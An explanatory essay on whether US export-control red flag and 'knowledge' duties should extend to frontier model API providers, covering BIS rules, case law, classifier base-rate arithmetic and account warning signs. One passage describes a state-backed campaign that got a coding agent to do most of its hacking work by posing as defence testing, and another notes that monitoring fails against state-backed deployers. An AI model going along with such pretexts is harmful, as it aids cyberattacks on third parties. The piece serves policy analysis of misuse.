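# What red flag duties would mean for frontier model API providers

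## How export controls and model APIs work

Export controls are laws that require a seller to obtain government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, sellers also have a red flag duty. A seller who notices a sign that the stated buyer, use or destination may be false or forbidden must look into it before going ahead with the sale.

Many customers use frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request over the internet to a model on the API provider's servers and gets an answer back. The provider sells access but never hands over the model itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access this way, and some of their customers use it to do harm. Should these companies have to treat signs of misuse as an exporter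 must treat a red flag?

### Why states control dual-use items

A triggered spark gap is a fast high-voltage switch used in hospital machines that break up kidney stones, and it can also fire the detonators of a nuclear weapon. Goods, software and technology that, like this switch, have both civilian and military or weapons uses are called dual-use items. Banning trade in them would hurt a country's own hospitals and factories, but ignoring it would eventually arm an enemy. Export controls therefore leave most trade open and have officials examine the sales that worry them.

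The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Part 730*, the opening part of the EAR, the rules cover dual-use items, purely civilian items, and some military items that do not warrant control under the separate arms regulations. Revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, whether in a demonstration or a spoken briefing, is a "release" and counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The European Union and the United Kingdom have their own dual-use controls.

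Congress set out the purposes of US export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense). They include preventing terrorism, deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out a foreign policy that protects human rights. Congress also required that controls be used only as far as necessary and only after full consideration of their economic effects. It acknowledged that controls imposed by one country alone are less effective for items that buyers can easily get elsewhere.

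### Licences, lists and end uses

A licence is government permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. According to BIS, only a relatively small percentage of exports under the EAR need one.

An export can need a licence because of the item itself. BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical parameters and gives each entry a classification number. An exporter finds the item's number, looks up the destination on a country chart, and learns whether the sale needs a licence and whether an exception applies. BIS justifies the list's great length by saying that precise criteria let exporters settle most cases without relying on an official's interpretation.

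An export can also require a licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do. An ordinary valve, for example, may require one because a missile programme will use it. When such a rule applies even to items on no control list, it is called a catch-all control. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* describes a $5.8 million settlement between BIS and a US company that was based on such a rule and involved unlisted goods. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on an individual company by sending it an "is-informed" letter that specifies which future transactions need a licence.

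A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 combines the two methods. It covers advanced computing chips already on the list and adds an end-use licence requirement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

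An exporter can answer questions about an item from a data sheet. End use is harder to establish, because the buyer may lie or may pass the item to an undeclared user or place, which is called diversion. The rules therefore have to specify how much a seller must find out. Many of the EAR's end-use rules depend on the seller's "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty.

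Under BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, a firm may rely on what the customer says if nothing suspicious reaches it in the normal course of business. Once a red flag appears, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's needs, the firm has a duty to inquire. If the inquiry leaves reason for concern, the firm should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. It cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding unfavorable information, which BIS calls self-blinding.

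### How a request reaches a model

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four tie API requests to an authenticated account. How much they know about the person behind the account varies. Anthropic's privacy policy, for example, provides for collecting identity documents in defined circumstances. Ansari distinguishes these measures from full "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the inquiries regulators require banks to make about who their customers are and what they do.

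The account holder then creates an API key, a long secret string that is sent with every request and identifies the account to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the account. Each request also includes a prompt, which is the text or other material for the model to work on. The provider's servers check the key, compare the account's traffic with its rate limit and pass the prompt to the model, which generates an output.

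Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many also run safety classifiers, which are separate programs that read a prompt or an output and estimate the probability of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists these estimates among the ways to detect misuse, along with signals from inside the model and manual audits of its outputs. If the estimate is high, a provider can block the output or examine the account. The paper also raises the possibility of restricting users who often trigger the monitors and reserving dangerous capabilities for vetted groups.

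In the last stage, the provider logs the request. Providers record the amount of text sent and received because they charge by it, and they usually keep the content temporarily too. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though some customers can have their content excluded from the logs or have none retained. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 for certain designated models. Investigators who start after the content is deleted have much less evidence.

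A valve exporter's staff can read each order, but staff at an API provider read at most a small fraction of requests. Ansari points out that these requests are fine-grained, arrive in high volume and are often written by other programs. Some developers give their heaviest users closer attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework that lists KYC screening for users "with high output needs".

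### Who stands between provider and user

The person who writes a prompt often has no account with the company that made the model. Amazon sells access to other companies' models through Bedrock, Microsoft sells OpenAI's through Azure, and Google sells Anthropic's alongside its own through Vertex AI. In these cases, the customer's account is with the cloud platform. A reseller buys access and sells it on. An application developer builds a product, such as a tutoring app, on a model and sends its users' prompts under its own API key.

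Large firms add an internal layer between their staff and the vendor. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway through which staff at a financial-services company reach several vendors' models. Each developer presents an internal credential, and the gateway supplies the vendor's credential without revealing it to the developer. The firm can trace a request to an individual, but the vendor can trace it only to the firm if it relies on the credential alone. The vendor is in much the same position as a manufacturer that sells through a distributor.

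Some intermediaries are also dishonest. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling the use of models, and rated none adequate against a deployer (the business that serves the model to users) backed by a state's resources.

### Which misuse is at issue

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to do harm, against the developer's wishes. The kinds of misuse most relevant to a red flag duty are help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance.

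*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a well-documented case of cyberattack, an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators built their system around Anthropic's coding agent, which did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. They targeted roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few. They got the model to comply by pretending to test defences. Woodward and Rogoyski note that documented misuse before 2025 was mostly assistance, such as improving phishing messages, which are also used in ordinary fraud.

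There is less public information about surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an OpenAI disclosure as evidence that providers can disrupt the use of their models for surveillance, but little detail is available on whether content classifiers played any part.

Some of these harms fit the purposes of export law better than others. The 2018 Act explicitly lists weapons proliferation and the disruption of critical infrastructure, and surveillance by a repressive government can fall under human rights. Ordinary fraud is not listed, so a duty copied directly from export law would probably omit it.

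### The law in December 2026

US law in December 2026 contains no general red flag duty for misuse of model APIs. In April, a Congressional Research Service summary reproduced in *From CRS* (2026) found that Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. By early December, three serious frontier AI bills had been proposed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. This design provides a check on models, not a duty to look into suspicious customers. The strongest of the three, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but harm that a customer intends is a separate problem.

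The White House has preferred voluntary agreements. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports voluntary standards that include independent audits. An executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. However, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that licensing exists in practice, partly because the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after the order.

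Export rules apply to parts of the AI industry, but an API provider that investigates a suspicious account today does so mainly under its own policies. A BIS policy statement of May 2025 warned about US persons who knowingly support the training of AI models for companies headquartered in China. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, goes further by requiring data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. But the rule is about chips, and it removed the control-list entry for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

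### The argument for a red flag duty

The case for extending the exporter's duty to API providers has five steps.

1. Some uses of model APIs cause the harms that export law aims to prevent.
2. API providers receive signs of those uses.
3. A knowledge standard with a duty to inquire would make providers act on the signs without vetting everyone.
4. Such duties have worked at bearable cost for dual-use goods.
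5. Therefore API providers should owe such a duty.

Much of the appeal of a red flag duty comes from step 3. A seller who has seen nothing suspicious may believe what the buyer says, so the duty would leave most customers alone. The obvious alternative is to check customers before giving them access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes this for large-scale computing power. Cloud companies would verify identities, document intended projects and deny unverified users access above a threshold.

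Premise 1 is the least contested, at least for cyberattacks, though people disagree about how much a model adds to what a determined attacker could do without it. People also disagree about the extent to which Premise 2 is true. Providers plainly catch some misuse, but intermediaries, short retention periods and plausible cover stories hide some from them, and nobody outside the companies knows what share they catch.

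Premise 3 is disputed over whether the duty would spare ordinary customers. An exporter comes across red flags while filling orders, whereas an API provider finds many of them by running classifiers over everybody's prompts, which a critic could fairly call vetting everyone. Premise 4 is doubtful on two points: whether red flag duties have kept dual-use goods from the wrong buyers, and whether they have placed too great a burden on lawful customers whom cautious sellers turned away. Someone could also accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion by arguing that answering a stream of requests is too unlike shipping goods for the exporter's duty to apply.

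## What counts as knowledge

Many of the EAR's end-use rules depend on a seller's "knowledge". A seller can have knowledge without being certain, but carelessness alone does not count. Exactly where the line falls matters a great deal to an API provider, because much of its information about a customer consists of probabilities estimated by software.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines "knowledge", and Carlson and Huneke quote the main text of the definition in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*. The definition treats "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of one term with the same meaning.

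The core of the definition is "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur". A provider would have this knowledge if a customer told its sales staff about plans to make a nerve agent with the model's help. The phrase "substantially certain to occur" suits exporters, who no longer control their goods by the time the goods reach the user. An API provider usually finds misuse while it is happening or afterwards, and then has to decide whether to answer the customer's next request.

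The definition also includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Awareness is a state of mind, so someone must actually have thought the fact very likely. The definition gives no number for "high probability".

The last part of the definition concerns proof. Because people rarely admit what they were thinking, BIS may infer awareness from their conduct. One basis is "the conscious disregard of facts known to a person", as when an employee reads a report linking an account to a hacking group and keeps serving the account without investigating further. The other is "willful avoidance of facts", or self-blinding, as when a manager suspects that a large customer is running scams and tells the abuse team to stay out of that customer's logs.

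Both are ways of proving awareness, not separate kinds of knowledge. Ignoring a fact that only weakly suggests misuse is poor evidence that anyone thought misuse very likely.

### Where the wording comes from

BIS borrowed its wording on knowledge from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. Congress rewrote that law's knowledge test in 1988 to deal with companies that paid a local agent and asked no questions about where the money went. An API provider that sells through a reseller can be in a similar position when a third party does the harm and the provider has reasons to suspect it. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of trade associations, dated the borrowing to the weapons-proliferation rules of 1991. Carlson and Huneke date it to 1996, when the Commerce Department rewrote the EAR.

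The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, contains an older, related definition. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. The bribery law kept that exception, but the EAR definition omits it. The omission probably matters little, since someone who sincerely believes a customer's cover story will seldom also think it very likely false.

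*Looking through a Glass Onion* (Carlson and Huneke, 2025) describes how prosecutors proved awareness in one bribery case, *United States v. Kozeny*. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state and that its privatisations were especially prone to it. He knew of press reports that his business partner had acted corruptly, and he put shell companies between himself and the partner. None of this was direct evidence of a bribe. Carlson and Huneke expect BIS to build cases the same way, using the lists of red flags that it and other agencies have published. They say that the risk of enforcement increasingly depends on the definition of knowledge.

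They also advise a company facing such signs to ship only after its checks give it actual knowledge that no evasion will happen. This advice is cautious and stricter than the definition, which requires BIS to show that the exporter was aware of a high probability of evasion and does not require the exporter to prove the opposite.

The Supreme Court gave its fullest account of wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that to be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The manufacturer met both requirements. The Court rejected the lower court's looser test, deliberate indifference to a known risk.

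An API provider would meet the *Global-Tech* test if its fraud team reported that a reseller's customers were very probably scammers, and its managers then had the reseller remove the data that identified those customers. The EAR definition is easier to satisfy because awareness of a high probability is enough. Under that definition, the managers would have knowledge even if they had done nothing to avoid learning the facts.

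### Knowledge and lesser grades of fault

Lawyers rank fault by what was in the person's mind. The table applies the usual grades to an API provider.

| Grade | What an enforcer must prove | An API case |
|---|---|---|
| Positive knowledge | The provider was sure, or practically sure | An investigator reads a customer's plan to break into a hospital's network with code from the model |
| Awareness of a high probability | Somebody thought the misuse very likely | An investigator concludes that a customer is almost certainly a front for a hacking group, and the account stays open |
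| Recklessness | Somebody saw a substantial and unjustifiable risk and took it | Managers know that a new model writes working attack code, and release it with no monitoring |
| Negligence | A reasonable provider would have noticed | The abuse team misses a pattern that a competent team would have caught |
| Strict liability | The forbidden thing happened | A provider serves a banned customer whose forged papers would have fooled anyone |

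Recklessness is the easiest to confuse with knowledge, because the Model Penal Code defines it as consciously disregarding a *risk*, while the EAR refers to consciously disregarding *facts*. The managers in the third row know that somebody will misuse the model but do not think any particular customer is very likely to, so they are reckless about misuse without having knowledge of it.

Negligence also falls outside the definition. The trade coalition pointed to the congressional report on the 1988 bribery amendments, under which mere negligence does not amount to knowledge. Other laws are broader. Carlson and Huneke cite the Iran Sanctions Act, which covers a person who "should have known". They call that phrase less elastic than "high probability", but it is wider in one respect because it can cover someone who never suspected anything.

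### Which violations need knowledge

Many violations of the EAR do not require knowledge. If an item is on the control list and its destination requires a licence, shipping it without one is a violation, even if the mistake was honest. A federal appeals court accepted civil penalties on this strict-liability basis in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). Criminal penalties, by contrast, require wilfulness.

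Under the US export end-use rules, knowledge creates the licence requirement, so an exporter that does not know an unlisted valve is bound for a chemical weapons plant needs no licence and has broken no rule. Knowledge is also part of some separate offences, such as selling or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. The Bureau of Industry and Security can add that charge to one for the unlicensed export itself.

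A red flag duty for API providers would resemble the end-use rules, because there is no control list of prompts and the same request for help with a phishing email could come from a criminal or from a company training its staff. Strict liability would penalize a provider for every customer who deceived it, so the knowledge test would have to distinguish which providers deserve a penalty.

### The 2004 attempt to lower the standard

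BIS once tried to make the test easier to apply. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed four changes to the definition:

- Awareness that a fact was "more likely than not" would replace awareness of a high probability.
- A party would have knowledge if "a reasonable person in that party's situation would conclude", after considering the facts and circumstances, that the fact was more likely than not.
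- The words "known to a person" would disappear from the phrase about consciously disregarding facts.
- The words "inter alia" (among other things) would let BIS infer awareness from evidence other than disregard and avoidance.

BIS described the switch to "more likely than not" as a clarification. In its experience, companies already treated a fact that was more likely than not as highly probable, and either applied for a licence or dropped the sale.

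Almost nobody who commented agreed. In BIS's *Record of Comments*, David Kirby of the firm CustomsPoint thought that most people without a law degree would take "more likely than not" to mean 51 per cent or more, and "high probability" to mean something like 80 to 100 per cent. Several groups of lawyers and exporters noted that "more likely than not" is the ordinary civil standard of proof, while courts link "high probability" to the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence. Boeing objected that some exporters already stopped at "more likely than not" to stay safely inside the law, and would stop earlier still if that became the legal standard.

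The reasonable-person test drew the heaviest criticism. Computer Associates, a software company, pointed out that lawyers use the reasonable person to define negligence, so the proposal would treat carelessness as "knowledge". The American Bar Association's international law section argued that the test would differ little in practice from strict liability. The section overstated its case, because a reasonable-person test still excuses a careful seller whom a clever buyer has fooled. But Computer Associates was right about negligence, and BIS had offered no evidence that the existing definition was letting anyone escape liability.

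BIS also offered exporters a safe harbour. To qualify, an exporter had to obtain any licence required for the item or destination, check the parties against government lists, and identify and resolve the red flags. It then had to send BIS a written report and wait for a response. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days but could ask for more time, and would not accept a licence application for the same deal in the meantime. The safe harbour did not protect an exporter that was actually aware that a forbidden use was more likely than not.

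Exporters predicted that hardly anyone would use the proposed safe harbour, because applying for a licence took about as long and gave a firmer answer. The trade coalition compared it to a bank that lends only to people who can prove they do not need the money. Sun Microsystems and others wanted a safe harbour that did not require reports. It would protect an exporter of low-risk goods that had screened its customers against the government's lists, unless the exporter actually knew of a problem.

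According to the Federal Register (2006), BIS received 18 comments, half of them from associations. It withdrew the whole proposal on 18 October 2006 because it concluded that the changes would neither clarify exporters' responsibilities nor make the rules more effective. The older definition of knowledge stayed in force, without the proposed safe harbour.

A 45-day review would be useless for API providers because a model answers a request in seconds. Sun's version would suit them better because they could run the required checks automatically. It would also protect providers from liability for serving the customers most worth catching, who are unlikely to open accounts under names on a government list.

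### Whose knowledge counts in a company

The definition refers to what "a person" knows, but an exporter is usually a company. Sun complained in 2004 that knowledge was an "anthropomorphic concept" when applied to a multinational business. Different departments collect information about the same customer for different reasons, and some of it is unrelated to any sale. To act like a single well-informed person, the company would have to connect all that information across thousands of employees.

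Under BIS's guidance, what an employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, and a company with no way to pass that knowledge to responsible senior staff may be self-blinding. US courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in their jobs, at least when the employees act partly for its benefit.

*BIS Orders Company to Conduct External Audit in Settlement* (Koenig and Sitkowski, 2014) reports that Amplifier Research, a Pennsylvania manufacturer, settled charges over 50 unlicensed exports of amplifiers to China, Russia and other countries. BIS's *Order Relating to Amplifier Research Corporation* lists 51 alleged violations because it also charges the company with acting with knowledge of the illegal exports.

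Timothy Gormley, who ran the company's export controls, certainly knew. According to the Export Law Blog, he put invented licence numbers on shipping documents, falsified classifications and lied to colleagues about licences. A judge sent him to prison for 42 months. The company accepted a $500,000 penalty, which the blog describes as suspended, and had to commission a full audit.

The blogger doubted that the company itself had acted with knowledge. Neither the definition nor the list of violations specifies when a company knows something. Senior managers had not audited Gormley's work, but BIS did not allege that they had ignored any warning about him. One reader replied that never checking could itself be wilful avoidance of facts. That stretches the phrase, because wilfully avoiding a fact requires suspecting it. The simpler explanation is that BIS treated Gormley's knowledge as the company's.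 Since the case ended in a settlement, no court examined either theory. BIS has continued to attribute employees' knowledge to their companies, as in its 2025 settlement with the chip-design software company Cadence.

An abuse investigator at an API provider would be in Gormley's position. If she concludes that a customer is very probably building malware and tells nobody, the provider probably has knowledge anyway.

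The case is harder when several employees each know only some of the relevant facts. The billing team may know that an account pays with a series of stolen cards, while an analyst knows that it asks for code to disable antivirus software. Neither thinks an attack very likely, though anyone who knew both facts would. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury combine what a bank's employees knew. In a 2010 case about fraud on the government, another appeals court refused to let separate employees' knowledge be combined to establish a guilty state of mind. The EAR's emphasis on awareness fits the second decision better, but BIS's warning about self-blinding gives companies a reason to combine the facts themselves.

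### A score that nobody has read

API providers also hold information that no employee has seen. A safety classifier may give an account a high score for cyberattack overnight and store the score in a log. If the customer breaks into a power company that afternoon, did the provider know?

Under the definition's wording, the provider probably did not have knowledge if no one had read the score. Awareness has to belong to a person, and an unread score is not yet one of the "facts known to a person". The 2004 proposal would have deleted those words. Under that version, an unread score would have come much closer to knowledge, because a reasonable person in the provider's place might well have read the logs.

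One export case points the other way. Thompson's *Yet Another U.S. Exporter Penalized for Unlicensed Exports* discusses Unisol International, which sold thermal imaging cameras to buyers in Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without the necessary licences. Another company had warned Unisol that such cameras needed a licence, after the US government intercepted that company's own shipment. BIS charged Unisol with five knowing violations, and Unisol settled for $250,000, of which BIS would waive $100,000 if Unisol committed no more violations. Thompson notes that BIS's charging letter leaves open whether anyone at Unisol read the warning. He would go further than BIS and hold exporters responsible for knowing facts reasonably available to them.

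A classifier score resembles the warning Unisol received in that both reach the company in the normal course of business. But a person sent Unisol the warning, and it stated a fact the company could easily check. A large provider's classifiers may produce thousands of scores a day, most of them false alarms. Unisol also settled, so its case shows what BIS was willing to allege but not what a court would accept.

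Another approach is to ask what the people who built the software knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The programs had no beliefs about the price, so the court looked at the programmer's state of mind. The engineers behind a safety classifier know in advance roughly how many misusers it will catch and how many innocent customers it will flag, but they do not know which customers are misusers.

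If managers deliberately avoid information, for example by switching off a classifier because it keeps flagging a valuable customer or by forbidding staff to open the results, their decision is evidence of what they suspected. Leaving a log unread because it has too many entries is much weaker evidence.

### How much a flag proves

Even if somebody reads every score, a flag from a seemingly excellent classifier may fall far short of showing a high probability of misuse. If a provider has 10 million accounts and 1 in 100,000 is misused for something very serious, there are 100 misusers. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 95 misusers and about 10,000 other accounts. Only about 1 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to misusers.

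The classifier flags 95 misused accounts and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 others (0.1 per cent). A flagged account therefore has about a 0.9 per cent chance (95 in 10,095) of being misused. The classifier rarely makes a mistake about an innocent customer, but there are so many innocent customers that its false flags far outnumber its correct ones.

Doing the same calculation in odds makes it easy to add more evidence. Before any flag, the odds of misuse are 1 to 99,999. A misuser is 950 times as likely as another customer to trigger the classifier (95 per cent against 0.1 per cent), so a flag raises the odds to 950 to 99,999, or about 1 to 105. If the provider then finds a second, independent sign that is 100 times as common among misusers as among other customers, such as a payment card linked to earlier attacks, the odds rise to 95,000 to 99,999, which is about a 49 per cent chance of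 misuse.

One flag falls far short of "high probability" on any reading, and two strong signs together do not reach Kirby's 80 per cent. To reach it, the provider would need a third independent sign at least 4.2 times more likely among misusers than among innocent users. If it relied on the classifier alone, it would have to cut false alarms by a factor of about 420, to roughly 24 innocent accounts in 10 million.

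The 2004 argument over wording would matter for the account at 49 per cent. Almost any further evidence against the customer would give the provider knowledge under a "more likely than not" standard, while a "high probability" standard would require considerably more.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the signs are independent. A security researcher who tests defences may trigger a cyber classifier and also use the servers that attackers use. If, among flagged accounts, the second sign is only 10 times as likely for misusers as for other users, the chance of misuse is about 9 per cent instead of 49. The second assumption is that misuse is extremely rare. If 1 account in 100 were committing fraud, a flag from an equally good fraud classifier would be right about 91 per cent of the time. A single flag could then amount to awareness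 of a high probability, at least if somebody at the provider had read it and knew how reliable it was.

### Why the duty to inquire needs a lower threshold

A red flag that doesn't establish knowledge can still be a reason to investigate. In the example, the flag makes misuse more than 900 times as likely. The 2004 draft described red flags as signs of a "heightened risk", and BIS has never required the risk to exceed 50% before a seller must ask questions. With that threshold, the questions would come too late to be much use.

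The provider in the example would have to examine about 106 accounts for each misuser it found. At an hour per account, the whole batch would take roughly 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five people. A large company could afford that once, but it would need about sixty people if the classifier produced a new batch every month. Waiting for the second sign would leave fewer accounts to examine. If half of misusers and 0.5 per cent of other customers showed it, about 98 accounts would remain, but the provider would miss half of the misusers the classifier had caught.

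Suppose a provider ignores all 10,095 flags. Its managers know that about 95 of the flagged accounts belong to misusers, yet they can truthfully say they never thought misuse likely on any one account. The end-use rules depend on knowledge about a particular transaction, so knowing about the flagged accounts as a group is probably not enough. If it were, providers would have a reason not to measure how well their classifiers work. The doctrine of wilful avoidance does not clearly cover this case either, because *Global-Tech* requires the person to believe already in a high probability, and 0.9 per cent is not high.

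Copying the exporter's duty for API providers has a weakness. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's know-your-customer guidance, tells exporters how to act under the knowledge standard but states that it "does not change or interpret the EAR". An exporter who ignores a red flag is therefore in trouble mainly because BIS can use the flag as evidence of knowledge. That works when an order plainly makes no sense for the buyer. But when misuse is rare and most flags are false, a provider could ignore them all and still not know of any particular misuse. To require API providers to look into such flags, legislators would have to make failing to inquire a violation in itself.

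## Red flags and the duty to inquire

In Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives exporters six steps for handling a red flag, from noticing something odd in an order to dropping the sale. BIS wrote the text in 1996 for firms whose staff read each order. Some of the steps suit an API provider well, but others are hard to apply if no one reads the orders.

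### From suspicion to decision

The exporter first decides whether there are any red flags. One of the Supplement's examples is a buyer in a country with a 220-volt supply ordering 120-volt equipment. The examples only illustrate what should cause "reasonable suspicion", so an exporter cannot ignore an oddity just because it is not on the list.

If the information a firm receives contains no red flag, the firm has "no affirmative duty" to verify the customer's statements or "go behind" them, unless another part of the EAR expressly requires a check. In that case, the firm may also repeat the customer's statements in its own filings. If there is a red flag, the firm must ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination.

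The phrase "information that comes to your firm" is difficult to apply to an API provider because every prompt reaches the provider's servers. If that is enough, the provider has already received every sign of misuse in its customers' prompts, and permission to take customers at their word is of little use. If only what staff or classifiers pick out counts, the provider controls how much it receives by choosing how much to scan. The second reading fits better with the EAR's definition of knowledge, which depends on somebody's awareness, but it places the lightest duty on providers that scan the least.

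The third step forbids self-blinding. The fourth asks firms to make sure that what employees notice reaches senior officials who can judge it.

After the inquiry, the firm looks at all the information again and decides whether it can explain or justify the red flag. If it can, it may go ahead. BIS sets no standard of proof for the explanation and does not approve it in advance. A firm that accepts a weak explanation and ships the goods risks BIS later saying that it had knowledge.

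A firm that is still worried at the sixth step must either drop the sale or send BIS the facts, for example in a licence application, and wait. The second option helps an exporter whose customer is honest but unusual, because an official makes the decision. API providers have no equivalent option, because no agency issues licences for ordinary API accounts. A provider that still has doubts must refuse the customer or accept the risk itself.

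BIS has also kept adding to the Supplement's list of red flags, which grew from 19 in November 2024 to 29 by the end of 2025. The first twelve are general, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, but most of the later ones concern chips. One of these covers a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements.

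Two of the newest flags show how unsettled the list is. Under Flag 28, companies that rent out computing power were supposed to ask certain foreign customers whether they intended to export the AI models they were training. The flag depended on the control-list entry for model weights, which BIS removed in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reported. Flag 29 goes further, requiring an exporter that knows a foreign party has an owner on the Entity List to work out how much of the party that owner holds. If the exporter cannot, it may need a licence. BIS suspended this flag in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

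### A list written for one industry

In May 2025, BIS published eleven more red flags for sellers of advanced chips and the servers that contain them, in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Several of them are about timing. The United States began restricting these chips in October 2022, so a customer that bought none before then might exist only to get around the restrictions, though honest start-ups founded since then raise the same flag.

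Other flags concern a customer's address or facilities. A customer may give only a residential address while ordering more chips than one person could use, or share an address with a party on a government blacklist. A data centre may be unable to confirm that it has the electricity, cooling and floor space to run the servers. This last sign is useful for chip sales because a power supply is hard to fake, but it doesn't help an API provider, whose customers need only a laptop. The eleventh flag, which comes closest to an API provider's problem, applies to a cloud company that does not or cannot affirm that none of its users are headquartered in China.

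The guidance also lists steps that sellers should take with new customers, whether or not they have seen a red flag. They should check the customer's ownership and date of incorporation, and obtain a signed certificate of the end use. They should also get written confirmation from the data centre that it can run the servers, preferably backed by a site visit or an independent auditor. BIS says that a customer's unwillingness to provide such statements may itself be a red flag.

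Under Supplement No. 3, a seller can wait until it receives suspicious information. Under the chip guidance, a seller should question new customers first and treat a refusal to answer as suspicious. This weakens one of the main arguments for a red flag duty, which is that it would leave unsuspicious customers alone. The 2025 steps were only recommendations, but the November 2026 rule made due diligence compulsory for data centres and chip exporters.

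BIS (2024) took a lighter approach with banks, whose volume of business is closer to an API provider's. A bank breaks the EAR if it finances or services an export knowing that the export involves a violation. BIS advised banks to look for red flags after a transaction and, where necessary, to act before handling another for the same customer. Banks should also screen some transactions as they happen, but according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance to Financial Institutions*, BIS expects them to check only the names they already have in the ordinary course of business, without requesting more.

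An API provider could do the same, answering most requests immediately and reviewing the account afterwards. This would work well against a hacking campaign that takes thousands of requests, because the provider could stop it partway through. It would work poorly when a single answer does most of the harm, as might happen with a weapons question.

### Export red flags on an API account

The table covers ten export red flags. Nine come from Supplement No. 3, and the tenth combines the supplement's flag about shared managers with the chip guidance's flag about shared addresses. The ratings are based on reasoning about how the two businesses work, not on measurements of how often each flag is right.

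| Export red flag | Nearest sign on an API account | How telling it is |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is reluctant to discuss the end use | The customer will not say what its application does | Weaker: many customers sign up without talking to anyone, and start-ups keep their plans secret |
| The product does not fit the buyer's business | A recipe app's account asks for help breaking into networks | As telling: the prompts show the mismatch directly |
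| The buyer has little or no business background | No company stands behind the account | Weaker: students and hobbyists are ordinary customers |
| The buyer offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance | The customer pays in a way that hides its identity | Weaker: the sums are often small, and paying in advance is normal |
| The buyer does not understand the product but still wants it | A beginner opens an account | Missing: beginners are welcome |
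| The buyer declines routine installation or training | None: an API needs no installation | Missing |
| A freight forwarder appears as the final destination | An account holder who claimed to be the user only passes on other people's requests | As telling, though openly declared resellers are ordinary |
| The shipping route is abnormal | Requests come from a country where the customer has no business | Weaker: firms rent servers abroad, and staff use software that hides their location |
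| The order includes parts for a hundred machines when the country has two | Traffic far exceeds what the declared product needs | Weaker: a successful app can grow overnight |
| A new buyer shares managers or an address with a blacklisted company | A new account shares a payment card or device with a banned one | As telling: the provider can check automatically |

Most of the weaker signs concern the customer's background or manner. In the market for industrial lasers, it is unusual for an unknown buyer to have no company and not want to talk. But API access is cheap and open to almost anyone, so a provider has many such customers, and nearly all of them are harmless.

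The red flag about fit still works for API providers because it compares what the customer said with what the customer does. A provider that can read prompts can see how its model is used, while an exporter sees the order but rarely what happens to the goods afterwards. To notice a mismatch, however, the provider must first know what the customer is supposed to be doing.

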